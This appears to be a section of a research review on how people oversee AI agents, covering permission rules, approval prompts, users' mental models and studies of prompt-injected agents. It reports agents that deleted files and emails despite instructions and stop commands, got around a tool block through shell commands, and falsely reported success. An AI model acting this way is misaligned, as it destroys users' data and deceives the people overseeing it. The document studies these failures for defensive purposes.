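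These percentages come from self-reports by volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may not hold for software practitioners in general. The study did not include people without technical training. They would probably see less, because the practitioners relied on skills that most people lack, such as comparing two versions of a file or reading a list of commands.

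The gap is probably smaller for some household tasks. Anyone can open the sent folder and read a letter, and a letter is easier to judge than a change to a program. It is harder to tell which files an agent has read. A tax return looks the same after an agent has opened it, so the household cannot check unless the product shows which files were read. Even among the practitioners, only 26.2% said they watched which files the agent read.

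### The public record of damage

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports that show how these gaps affect real files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and concern 13 products, mainly coding agents. They include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then used a model to label the full set and reviewed its output.

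Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything without asking, often called "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, a prompt appeared but did not tell the user what they needed to know. Some reports involve both. So in most of these cases, the user saw no approval request. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts, which is covered in a later section comparing advance rules with individual approvals.

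The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than review by users did, and the model itself contributed to 168, again with overlaps. Better prompts would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, including cases where an agent used a shell command to get around a block on an ordinary file tool.

The reports also show that asking the agent is a poor substitute for seeing what it did. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

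Users themselves seem to have done better. Among the reports that record when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. These figures probably overstate how often users notice harm, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. The unnoticed cases mostly came from security researchers who had found silent leaks of passwords or keys. Noticing the harm also did not ensure recovery. Of the cases where the outcome is known, 40% involved a permanent loss and another 29% took substantial work to repair.

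In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases, covering chatbots and voice assistants as well as agents that edit files. They sorted the failures into 12 types and asked what the people involved could know, see, stop and undo. Eight of the types bear directly on those abilities. An incident can count under more than one type.

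| What the user could not do | Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | The AI's role is unclear | 88 | Customers took an invented policy from Cursor's support agent, "Sam", for an official statement |
| Know | The source of information is unclear | 224 | ChatGPT attributed articles it had made up to real *Guardian* reporters |
| See | The system's activity is hidden | 38 | A couple learned from a third person that Alexa had sent him their private conversation |
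| See | An error goes unnoticed | 152 | Faulty access code from the website builder Lovable went out in more than 170 apps |
| Stop | The user lacks control | 81 | Replit's agent deleted a company database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Stop | There is no time to intervene | 60 | A Cursor agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Stop | An attempt to stop the system fails | 42 | An agent deleted more than 200 emails while its user sent stop commands from her phone |
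| Undo | No effective repair is possible | 42 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin |

The low count for hidden activity, 38 incidents, is weak evidence against giving visibility so much weight, because public records rarely describe what was on the user's screen and the 152 unnoticed errors are also failures of visibility. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people have reported, not how often each failure happens.

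One of the 38 closely resembles the household's situation. A user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had reportedly disappeared.

In 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no time to stop it, which supports the caution about step 4. Of these, 54 involved systems that worked largely on their own. For example, a user who sees a database being deleted can do little if the deletion takes nine seconds.

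Wang and colleagues conclude that these abilities depend on the system's setup as well as the model, and most of all on how much the agent completes between the points at which a person takes part. They did not test this by running the same model under different setups, and the more independent systems in their collection are also the newer ones, so some of the difference may have other causes. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters when choosing a mode, because a user who switches from Manual to Auto to avoid interruptions also gives up chances to see what the agent is about to do.

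### Whether more disclosure would solve the problem

Showing users every command, file and step of the agent's reasoning would help with some of the failures above, such as an automated approval that the product doesn't display. It would help much less with prompts, because many of them already show the full command.

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex. A user has asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file in the folder above the current one. Codex asks permission to run a short script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for both words. The user can also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Everything on the screen is accurate, but the user has to work out from the code that the script changes one word in one file.

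Even an expert can't tell from the prompt what some other commands will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. `cargo build`, a standard command for assembling a program, can run a script hidden in a malicious component, and that script can read the user's login key. Printing the command in larger type or adding a general warning would not show users what it will run, and some warnings make people trust a system more, as the section on users' beliefs describes.

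Software often cannot predict what a command will do, but it can run the command provisionally and report the changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive locations, naming the file instead of the command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. These results do not show whether a person without training would spot a problem in the final list of changes.

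The method suits files better than messages, since nobody can put a sent email on hold. For messages, the equivalent is to show the user the finished text before it is sent. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes a similar arrangement for people who use their own connected accounts in a shared workplace channel. They can review every result before Claude posts it, or only those that a check for sensitive content flags. Users who can't interpret a tool call can still see that a reply contains their home address.

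Users may not read everything they are shown. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of it, although many also wanted better records. The researchers conclude that products should make the important parts easier to find, such as unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used.

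*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes users who left their companion's diaries or letters unread out of respect. But one of them stepped in at once when her companion revealed her occupation in a public forum. The study proposes "protective visibility", which would give users a clear view of the records a system keeps about them, including what a request to forget removes, and of actions with consequences outside the relationship, such as public posts, messages to other people and purchases.

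That principle would suit the household well if it also covered deletions and file access. Cowork already asks before permanent deletions, so the content of the question is what matters. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be reversed and how. For the family with the photographs, a useful prompt would have included the folder's name, the fact that it held 15 years of pictures, and whether they could get it back.

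## The words in which users can state a rule

Suppose the person with the inbox and the household documents wants a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes anything. Cowork already asks before permanently deleting files, but whether it asks before deleting mail, calendar entries or documents in other connected apps depends on separate settings. How well the person can state the rule depends on the words the product accepts.

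Products and research systems let users state rules in roughly four vocabularies. Users can name technical units, such as tools, file paths and web domains, or choose fixed options from a menu. They can also use consequence categories, which group actions by their effect on the user, such as spending money or deleting something, or write rules in ordinary sentences.

| Vocabulary | The rule about deletion | What it can express | What the user must know | How it fails |
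|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical units | `Bash(rm *)` on the "ask" list, and a similar entry for every other tool that deletes | Exact limits on tools, folders, sites and commands | Which tools exist, what they do and how rules combine | The agent reaches the same data by a route the rule does not name |
| Fixed options | "Always ask" | Only the choices the provider foresaw | What the provider counts under each label | No option fits, so the user settles for one that is too strict or too loose |
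| Consequence categories | "Delete something: ask me first" | One limit across every tool with the same effect | Which effects they mind | The software puts a tool in the wrong category, or the category is too broad |
| Ordinary sentences | "Ask me before you delete anything" | Almost anything, including exceptions and reasons | What they want, and how the model will read it | The model reads the sentence differently or loses it |

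### Technical units

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write very exact rules. The agent runs typed commands through a tool called `Bash`, and the command `rm` deletes files. If a user puts `Bash(rm *)` on the "ask" list, the program stops for confirmation whenever the agent tries to use `rm`. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that many research systems use similar units. One of them, Progent, generates symbolic rules about tools and their arguments.

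To write these rules, the user must know how they combine. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and the first match decides. An "ask" rule therefore prompts the user even when a more specific "allow" rule matches the same call. Someone who wrote "ask me about deletions" and then "allow deletions in the downloads folder" would probably expect the second rule to be an exception, but the agent would keep asking. The user must also know that removing the space from `Bash(ls *)`, which covers the command that lists files, makes the rule cover `lsof`, a different program, as well.

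The more serious problem is that a rule against `rm` does not cover every way to delete a file. A short Python script can do the same. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through Bash commands, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. A developer may know to look for the second route, but the household would see a rule against deletion in the list and have little reason to suspect that it was incomplete.

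### Menus and a rule builder for non-programmers

Fixed options such as "Allow read actions" spare users from having to word a rule themselves. But with a menu that has one level for reading and another for writing, users cannot set the rule "you may draft letters but never delete them", because drafting and deleting both count as writing.

Menus can express much more if users can combine the options. *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface of this kind for people who cannot program. The researchers used it with Riddle Books, an educational game that teaches children to draw diagrams of word problems. Experts had written about 100 new hints, and the researchers wanted an AI system to choose among them. A hint that helps in one situation can mislead a child in another, so someone had to specify which of about 540 situations each hint was safe in.

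The researchers gave this job to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group judged a single situation at a time. The other built rules from dropdown menus, which started with "The action applies to" and then offered all situations, no situations or a condition. This second group could press a button to see examples of what their rule included and excluded.

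Conditions become difficult when they need brackets. A household might want to let an agent delete a file if (it is a photo AND it has a duplicate) OR (it is in the downloads folder AND it is over a year old). Software that read this from left to right would require every file to be over a year old, including the duplicate photos. The interface added the brackets itself. After each condition, users chose only whether the next "and" or "or" belonged inside or outside the last bracket. Mandel and colleagues proved that this choice is enough to build any logical combination of the available conditions, because every such combination can be rewritten as groups of "and" conditions joined by "or".

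Of the situations that the rule builders' rules marked as safe, 41% were correct, compared with 24% for the workers who judged individual cases. Each group cost about $109, but the rules approved 1,246 situations, while the other group approved 269. This is early evidence that a good interface can let more people contribute to a safety rule, since the workers didn't need programming skills or training in AI.

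This evidence is limited, though. The 1,246 approvals came from only seven workers, after the researchers excluded anyone whose rule left out a situation already known to be safe. Workers could choose their task, so those who built rules may have been more capable or more patient. Most of what their rules allowed was wrong, and Mandel and colleagues did not consider the results ready for direct use. They suggested that experts could check the workers' rules instead of writing new ones.

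Case-by-case judgement may also have more potential than this comparison suggests. In two earlier experiments, workers had to explain each "yes" but not each "no", and 87% and 73% of their approvals were correct. The comparison with rules did not use this method. Giving workers almost three times as many tutorial questions did not make them more accurate.

The researchers had also written eight conditions that described the children's diagrams, so the workers only had to combine them. Somebody would have to do the same for a household's mail and files, writing conditions that software can check reliably, such as "has a duplicate" or "comes from the school".

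### Consequence categories

A rule about a consequence can cover mail, files and calendar entries, including those in an app the user connects later. The user only has to decide whether they mind the consequence, and software has to work out which tools cause it. Yan measured how accurately a language model can do this.

Yan's prototype works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Its main part is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tools and handles each tool in four steps.

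1. When the agent looks up which tools are available, the proxy gives Claude Sonnet 5 each tool's name, description and list of inputs.
2. The model labels what the tool can do (such as read, send, spend or delete), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
3. The proxy stores these labels and compares them with the user's rules when the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the strictest applies.
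4. The proxy lets the call through, asks the user or blocks it. It also asks if no rule matches or the model's confidence in its labels is below 0.6.

The separate label for data is useful because some harmless-looking actions involve sensitive material. Reading a bank record changes nothing, but a user may still want to forbid it.

To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently and mostly agreed. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test. The model's full set of action labels matched the people's in 69.0% of cases, and its main action matched in 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% on sensitive data and 86.9% on effects outside the user's own environment.

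The 90.0% figure overstates how well the labels work for someone who wants to forbid deletion. A calendar tool might mainly edit events but also be able to delete them. If the model labels it "modify" and misses "delete", the label for the main action is still correct, but a rule against deletion will not catch the tool.

Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools, including the 20 used to refine the instructions.

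| Method | Full set of action labels correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the tool's description and inputs | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Software looks for words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Software assigns a broad level (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Software copies the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The broad levels resemble the fixed options on a permission menu, so their 16.7% gives a rough idea of how much detail such a menu loses. A provider could define its levels more carefully than this simple method did.

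Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how labelling mistakes would affect a user's rules. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the proxy asked the user about low-confidence labels, the share of tools that could get past the rules fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

Suppose a user has connected 50 tools, ten of which can delete something, and sets deletion to "never". At these rates, the rule would on average miss 10 × 0.14 = 1.4 of the deletion tools and wrongly stop 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 of the others. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of missing at least one deletion tool is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. The table also shows the results for a user with only five deletion tools.

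| Assumed mix of 50 tools | When the model is unsure | Deletion tools missed, on average | Other tools stopped or sent to the user, on average | Chance of missing at least one deletion tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 can delete, 40 cannot | The proxy uses the label anyway | 1.4 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 10 can delete, 40 cannot | The proxy asks the user | 1.1 | 2.8 | 69% |
| 5 can delete, 45 cannot | The proxy uses the label anyway | 0.7 | 1.8 | 53% |
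| 5 can delete, 45 cannot | The proxy asks the user | 0.6 | 3.2 | 44% |

A real household might do better. Yan made the test difficult on purpose, and the collection contains more developer and database tools than most people would connect. The 14% also covers all types of action, so the rate for deletion alone may differ. A missed tool does no harm unless the agent uses it to delete something.

When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave five of the tools different action labels on different runs. Asking the user about uncertain labels catches few mistakes, because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker could write. Yan concludes that the mapping is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

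Even with perfect labels, a category can be too broad. "Delete something" covers both moving an advertisement to the trash and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The model also labels a tool once, without using the details of each call, such as the recipient of an email. Yan's experiment with 113 participants, described in the section on advance rules, tested how people without a software background use such categories.

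### Ordinary sentences

In an ordinary sentence, such as "delete old newsletters, but keep anything from the school", users can make distinctions that a category cannot express. They don't need technical terms, but they do have to know what they want and word it so that the model interprets it as they intended.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this with a related task, filtering online comments. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities. The participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove" to record their own preferences. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each of three systems, in random order.

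- **Labelling examples:** participants marked more comments as "keep" or "remove", and a machine-learning program learned from their choices. It selected the comments it was least sure about for them to label next.
- **Writing rules:** participants listed words and phrases that a comment had to contain, with optional exceptions. The system suggested similar phrases and could catch spelling variants.
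- **Prompting a language model:** participants described unwanted comments in their own words and could add examples. The model could also rephrase their descriptions.

The researchers then compared each filter's decisions with the participant's original 100. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. The F1 score combines the two, and all three measures run from 0 to 1. The table shows the average advantage of prompting over the other methods. "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant.

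| Measure | Over labelling, after 5 minutes | Over labelling, after 15 minutes | Over rules, after 5 minutes | Over rules, after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.131 | 0.074 (n.s.) | 0.031 (n.s.) | −0.023 (n.s.) |
| Recall | 0.190 | 0.205 | 0.277 | 0.232 |
| F1 score | 0.159 | 0.141 | 0.155 | 0.105 |

Prompting was better mainly because it caught more of the unwanted comments. A participant could name ten offensive words and rely on the model to recognise others like them, while a rule needed the full list. By the end, precision was 0.097 higher for rules than for labelling. Overall accuracy, the share of all 100 decisions that matched, did not differ significantly between the methods.

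Prompting also reached its limit quickly. On average, participants had 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. After that, they changed their prompts less often and gained little. The keyword rules caught more and more comments throughout the 15 minutes, so the gap between the two methods narrowed.

Precision hardly improved with either prompts or rules, because participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of making their existing descriptions more exact. Many struggled to explain fine distinctions to the model, such as between a mild insult and a serious attack. The model's mistakes could also be baffling. One participant's filter removed "Jessica is the best", and another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but the filter still let it through.

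To get around these problems, some participants made their prompts more like the other methods. They wrote lists of forbidden words to stop the model from generalising too far, or added examples when they could not describe what they meant.

Each method was easiest for a different kind of preference. Participants found labelling easiest when they recognised an unwanted comment on sight but could not say what was wrong with it, and they rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. Keyword rules were easiest for filtering out a specific topic or event, such as a bombing. Prompts were easiest for a clear but general preference, such as removing hate speech. Participants had no clear favourite when they ranked the methods for real use. Some preferred rules despite their lower recall, because they could see exactly why the filter had removed a comment.

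The study used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which was almost three years old by October 2026. A current model would probably misread fewer examples, and the plateau might come later or at a higher level. Better models would help less with preferences that people cannot put into words. The study was also small, and all its comments were in English and about one political topic.

Mistakes can also be more serious when a rule limits an agent than when it filters comments. If a comment filter is right most of the time, its owner sees a few unpleasant comments and can adjust it, but an agent with a similarly reliable deletion rule may still delete the family photographs. The results suggest that ordinary sentences are a good way to start a rule, which the user can then correct with examples. Wang and colleagues propose a similar combination for content filters, in which people label a few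 examples and a language model suggests a description of them.

### Saying a rule and having it enforced

An agent may break a clearly worded rule even when the model interprets it correctly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about the incident.

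According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue posted screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut down its processes.

Yue's instruction was hard to misunderstand. The same routine had run well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue explained that her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the agent's software compresses earlier material to make room. Yue wrote that her original instruction was lost in this process. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the test inbox as small, and it could not have revealed the problem if it never filled the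 available space.

These accounts rely on Yue's own posts, and she was not certain of the cause. Before the incident, she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one. Whatever the cause, her rule existed only as text for the model to follow, and no separate program checked whether she had approved a deletion.

Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules regardless of any written instructions. Compaction could drop an instruction from the model's context, but it would not remove a rule from the program's settings. Lecture slides from UT Austin also distinguish between when an agent must ask permission and what it can access. They recommend that the operating system enforce limits on files and network access, so that the limits hold even when the agent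 is wrong about what it is doing.

Least privilege would have set a similar limit on Yue's agent. With read-only access until she approved its suggestions, the agent could not have deleted anything through the mail account, even if it lost her instruction.

After the incident, the agent apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". This may make another mistake less likely, but the new rule is again text, which works only if the model follows it. A user could easily mistake the "hard rule" for a change in the agent's permissions.

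Whether a rule can be enforced depends on whether it reaches the program that controls the model's tools or only the model, not on how it is worded. A user who types `deny: Bash(rm *)` into a chat is only making a request, while in Yan's prototype the plain words "delete something" refer to a rule that the proxy applies to every call. Few users can tell from the screen whether their words reach that program.

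A product could reduce this confusion by recognising a sentence such as "never delete anything", listing the deletion tools and offering to block them. The list would depend on labels like the ones Yan tested, so it might leave something out, but the person with the inbox might notice that their calendar was missing.

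## What users believe about how AI agents work and fail

Users will notice that the calendar is missing from a list of blocked tools only if they already suspect that an agent could delete something there. That suspicion comes from their mental model, the simplified picture of a system that people use to predict what it will do. Everyone relies on mental models, including engineers.

People set limits against failures they can imagine. Someone who pictures the agent as a fast but clumsy secretary may insist on reading its replies before they go out, because secretaries sometimes misjudge the tone. But that person has no reason to worry about which messages the agent reads unless they believe that the text of a message can change what the agent does.

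A limit on an outcome can protect users even from causes they never thought of. If a user blocks payments for fear of a mistyped amount, the block also stops a payment an attacker requests. But many settings trade safety against convenience, and a user who can't imagine the attack will see only the inconvenience.

Security researchers were studying users' mental models long before AI agents existed. Wash described eight "folk models", informal theories that home computer users hold about threats to their data. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups them into four about viruses and four about hackers. Wash argued that understanding why people behave as they do requires knowing the model behind their decisions. Camp identified five models, which treat computer risks as matters of physical security, medicine, crime, warfare or markets.

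Users may take different precautions depending on the threat they picture. Someone who thinks of viruses might install a scanner, and someone who thinks of hackers might choose a stronger password. Both precautions are sensible, but neither helps much when an assistant follows an instruction in an email it was asked to summarise, because the computer has no virus and the assistant already has legitimate access to the mailbox.

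### Where people think their data goes

Wang and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, about where their information goes when a chatbot works with other services. Each participant used invented personal details to arrange a hotel stay in New York, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT. Gemini searched through Google's hotel service and ChatGPT through Expedia. They stopped before the final step and drew the path they thought their data had taken. The researchers found four mental models, which they named after the chatbot's role.

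| Model | Who handles the data, apart from the user | Trust in the chatbot | Held about Gemini | Held about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot, then its parent company | Separate from trust in the company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot, then the company, then the hotel service | Follows trust in the company | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and company as one, sometimes with the hotel service | The same as trust in the company | 4 | 0 |
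| Agent | The chatbot, then the hotel service | The company does not come into it | 9 | 21 |

All 21 participants, including the five who worked in IT or software, left OpenAI out of their mental models of ChatGPT. Twenty had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo gave people a familiar clue about what was happening, while Google's hotel service was hard to tell apart from the rest of Google. Being more comfortable with ChatGPT did not mean that participants understood it better, and the researchers judge all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate.

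The comparison was somewhat uneven because ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time and sent people on to Expedia, so thinking of it as a go-between was partly correct. The study also found no strong link between a person's mental model and the privacy notices they wanted. That counts against the idea that beliefs neatly determine which protections people ask for, although 21 interviews could easily miss a moderate link.

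Still, someone whose picture of the system leaves out OpenAI has little reason to look for a setting that controls what OpenAI does with their conversations. A larger survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), suggests that many people don't know about such settings. It screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, in a sample that closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 906 people who used chatbots at least once a week. More than half (53.8%) did not know that providers could use their data to improve a model, 76.5% were unsure whether they could opt out, and only 14.1% knew that they could.

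The survey also asked what people did with their chatbots at work and in their free time.

| Reported behaviour | At work (601 people) | In free time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content that they had not created themselves | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Gave the chatbot access to another program, such as email or a calendar | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Never removed sensitive details from what they entered | 18.8% | 25.8% |
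| Said they did not use the chatbot with sensitive information | 28.8% | 36.7% |

People who did both had the combination that makes prompt injection dangerous. The figures probably understate how many users of today's agents are in this group, because a connected mailbox supplies outside content automatically, while in 2024 users typically had to paste or upload it themselves.

At least 92% of respondents said they never shared passwords, bank details or passport numbers at work. Many people seem to understand the danger of giving away a secret reasonably well, but they have a weaker understanding of the danger of letting a chatbot read someone else's text. About a quarter had tried to get an answer after the chatbot refused, out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. These people knew guardrails mainly as an obstacle, which does little to prepare them to set up their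 own.

All of these findings are self-reported, and Grosse and Ebert stress that risky behaviour does not always lead to harm. Someone who uploads a supplier's PDF may know the risk and accept it.

### Working with a compromised agent

In February 2026, a larger experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice when an agent has started to work against them. The 303 participants were recruited online, and most were well educated and used AI frequently. Each did three of nine tasks with an agent's help: writing cover letters, ranking job applicants, preparing a medical report, assessing code, choosing a software library, researching a question, booking an appointment and a flight, answering email, and comparing transport prices.

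The researchers had tampered with what the agent read, what it remembered or one of its tools. The agent still appeared to do its job, but it might favour one applicant, exaggerate a patient's symptoms or pass private details to an outsider. Participants did not know the study was about security. Beforehand, 75.9% said they often checked AI output, and 75.3% felt confident they could spot problems.

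With only a general notice at the start, 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything in the output had seemed unusual or questionable. The paper's other headline figure, 2.7%, covers those who could also correctly describe what had gone wrong. Both figures are discouraging for providers that tell users to watch for signs of prompt injection.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. The average across all the warning conditions was 14.1%, or about 43 people if it is a share of participants, yet they report that 85 people perceived an attack. The numbers fit if each person had three chances to notice an attack, in which case 28% of participants noticed something at least once. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for its three groups (about 100 each in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another),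 so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

The low rates also reflect more than users' beliefs. In the email task, the agent deleted the evidence, so even a suspicious user had little to find.

Li and colleagues identified six ways users' thinking fails, based on participants' comments and behaviour. The last column applies them to the household with the connected inbox.

| Failure mode | What the user does | What it might look like at home |
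|---|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrates on the job and has no attention left for security | Approves a reply to the plumber without noticing a second recipient |
| Partial verification | Checks the first few results and trusts the rest | Reads three drafts and lets the next 20 go out |
| Utility override | Accepts a known risk because the tool is so useful | Leaves sending switched on because approval is a nuisance |
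| Transparency preference | Takes a warning as a sign of a good system | Picks a looser mode because the app shows alerts |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent that performs well is also safe | Connects the tax folder because the mail summaries were good |
| Vigilance degradation | Checks less after good experiences | Stops looking at the sent folder after a quiet month |

Better information could correct some of these. A person can learn that good performance doesn't prove safety. But tunnelling is a shortage of attention, so it can affect even someone who knows the danger. Li and colleagues argue that the modes reinforce one another: users check a useful agent less, trust it more as it keeps succeeding, and eventually rely on its judgement instead of their own. They illustrate this with participants' remarks, but a session of about 40 minutes is too short to show the whole process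 in any participant.

The study also claims that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. But the sample questionnaire describes the manipulation before the question about its seriousness, so the rating reflects what people thought once they knew about the attack. They may not have seen any danger while they worked.

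### Warnings that reassure

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The table shows how often participants noticed something, overall and by technical background. "Technical professionals" are people with advanced IT or coding expertise.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | General users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
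| An alert that interrupts when output looks suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The interrupting alert worked best, but its effect depended on how easily people could check the result. For cover letters, detection rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert, and for web research it rose from 9.8% to 50%. The increase was smaller for email (9.3% to 15%) and transport prices (7.9% to 15%). Users warned about a mailbox have to work out which message to doubt, while those warned about a letter have only one page of text to check.

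Many participants who saw the two stronger warnings and still missed the attack said that their trust in AI systems had increased, because they took the warning as evidence that somebody was looking after them. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

Li and colleagues also use this remark to argue that interruptions can build lasting trust, and they note that people who saw the alert found the experience pleasant. But within that group, the people the alert failed to help, who missed the attack, rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who noticed something rated it 3.96. A provider that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could easily keep ones that don't work.

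### Why technical experts did no better

Technical professionals noticed less than general users did, whichever warning they saw. The gap was clearest in two programming tasks. When the agent recommended a malicious software library, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of general users. When it misjudged a piece of code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of general users noticed.

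Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They think experts used their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent had reached its answer honestly. This is plausible, since a programmer has good reason to be pleased with tidy code.

The evidence that experts do worse is weak, though. The paper reports no significance test for the difference, and gaps of three or four percentage points between groups this small could be due to chance. According to its appendix, people with relevant backgrounds also received the medical and programming tasks, so the overall gap may partly reflect harder tasks. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

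Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. This difference is statistically significant and would remain so after a correction for comparing ten factors. The groups may have differed in their tasks or in other ways, so the result does not show that education makes people less observant, but it does make it harder to believe that more schooling would solve the problem.

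### Whether experience and training help

A study of manipulated websites suggests that people may not improve their mental models of agents simply by using them and seeing what goes wrong. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 39 people in the United States each completed six web tasks, such as looking up a flight, on pages the researchers had altered to obtain private data, sell an unwanted membership or disrupt the task. Before and after each task, participants rated their willingness to leave such a task to an AI agent. Their willingness did not change significantly for any of the six types of manipulation.

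The participants did these tasks themselves and never saw an agent fail, because the researchers tested agents on the same pages separately. The result therefore doesn't show that people keep trusting an agent after seeing it leak data. Chen and colleagues suggest that many participants may not have realised that the pages contained attacks. If so, they had no new reason to change their minds. A household that doesn't notice its agent sending a document to the wrong person is in the same position, and may trust the agent more after a month without visible trouble.

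People also can't safely predict an agent's mistakes from their own. Emotional sales language persuaded about two-thirds of human participants to take a paid membership, but it worked on the agents in fewer than 3% of cases. When the page preselected the membership, the agents left it selected in 74% to 100% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often people did the same, 35.9% and 76.9%, so it is unclear whether people were more careful than the agents. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses, which would make users' older beliefs about agents even less reliable.

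Li and colleagues propose "security flight simulators", in which people face a simulated attack and then learn what happened. This might teach people more than ordinary experience does, and their study offers some support for the idea. Only 24% of participants noticed the general warning at the start, so telling people to be careful has limits. People who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed attacks more often than those who had not (9.5% against 5.0%). In the two groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future.

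That last figure is weak evidence because it leaves out the people who noticed nothing, who were less likely to say they would be more careful and presumably need the training most. Those who did notice an attack trusted AI less to begin with, so some of them were probably careful already. They also answered just after the experiment, when almost anyone would say they had learned a lesson.

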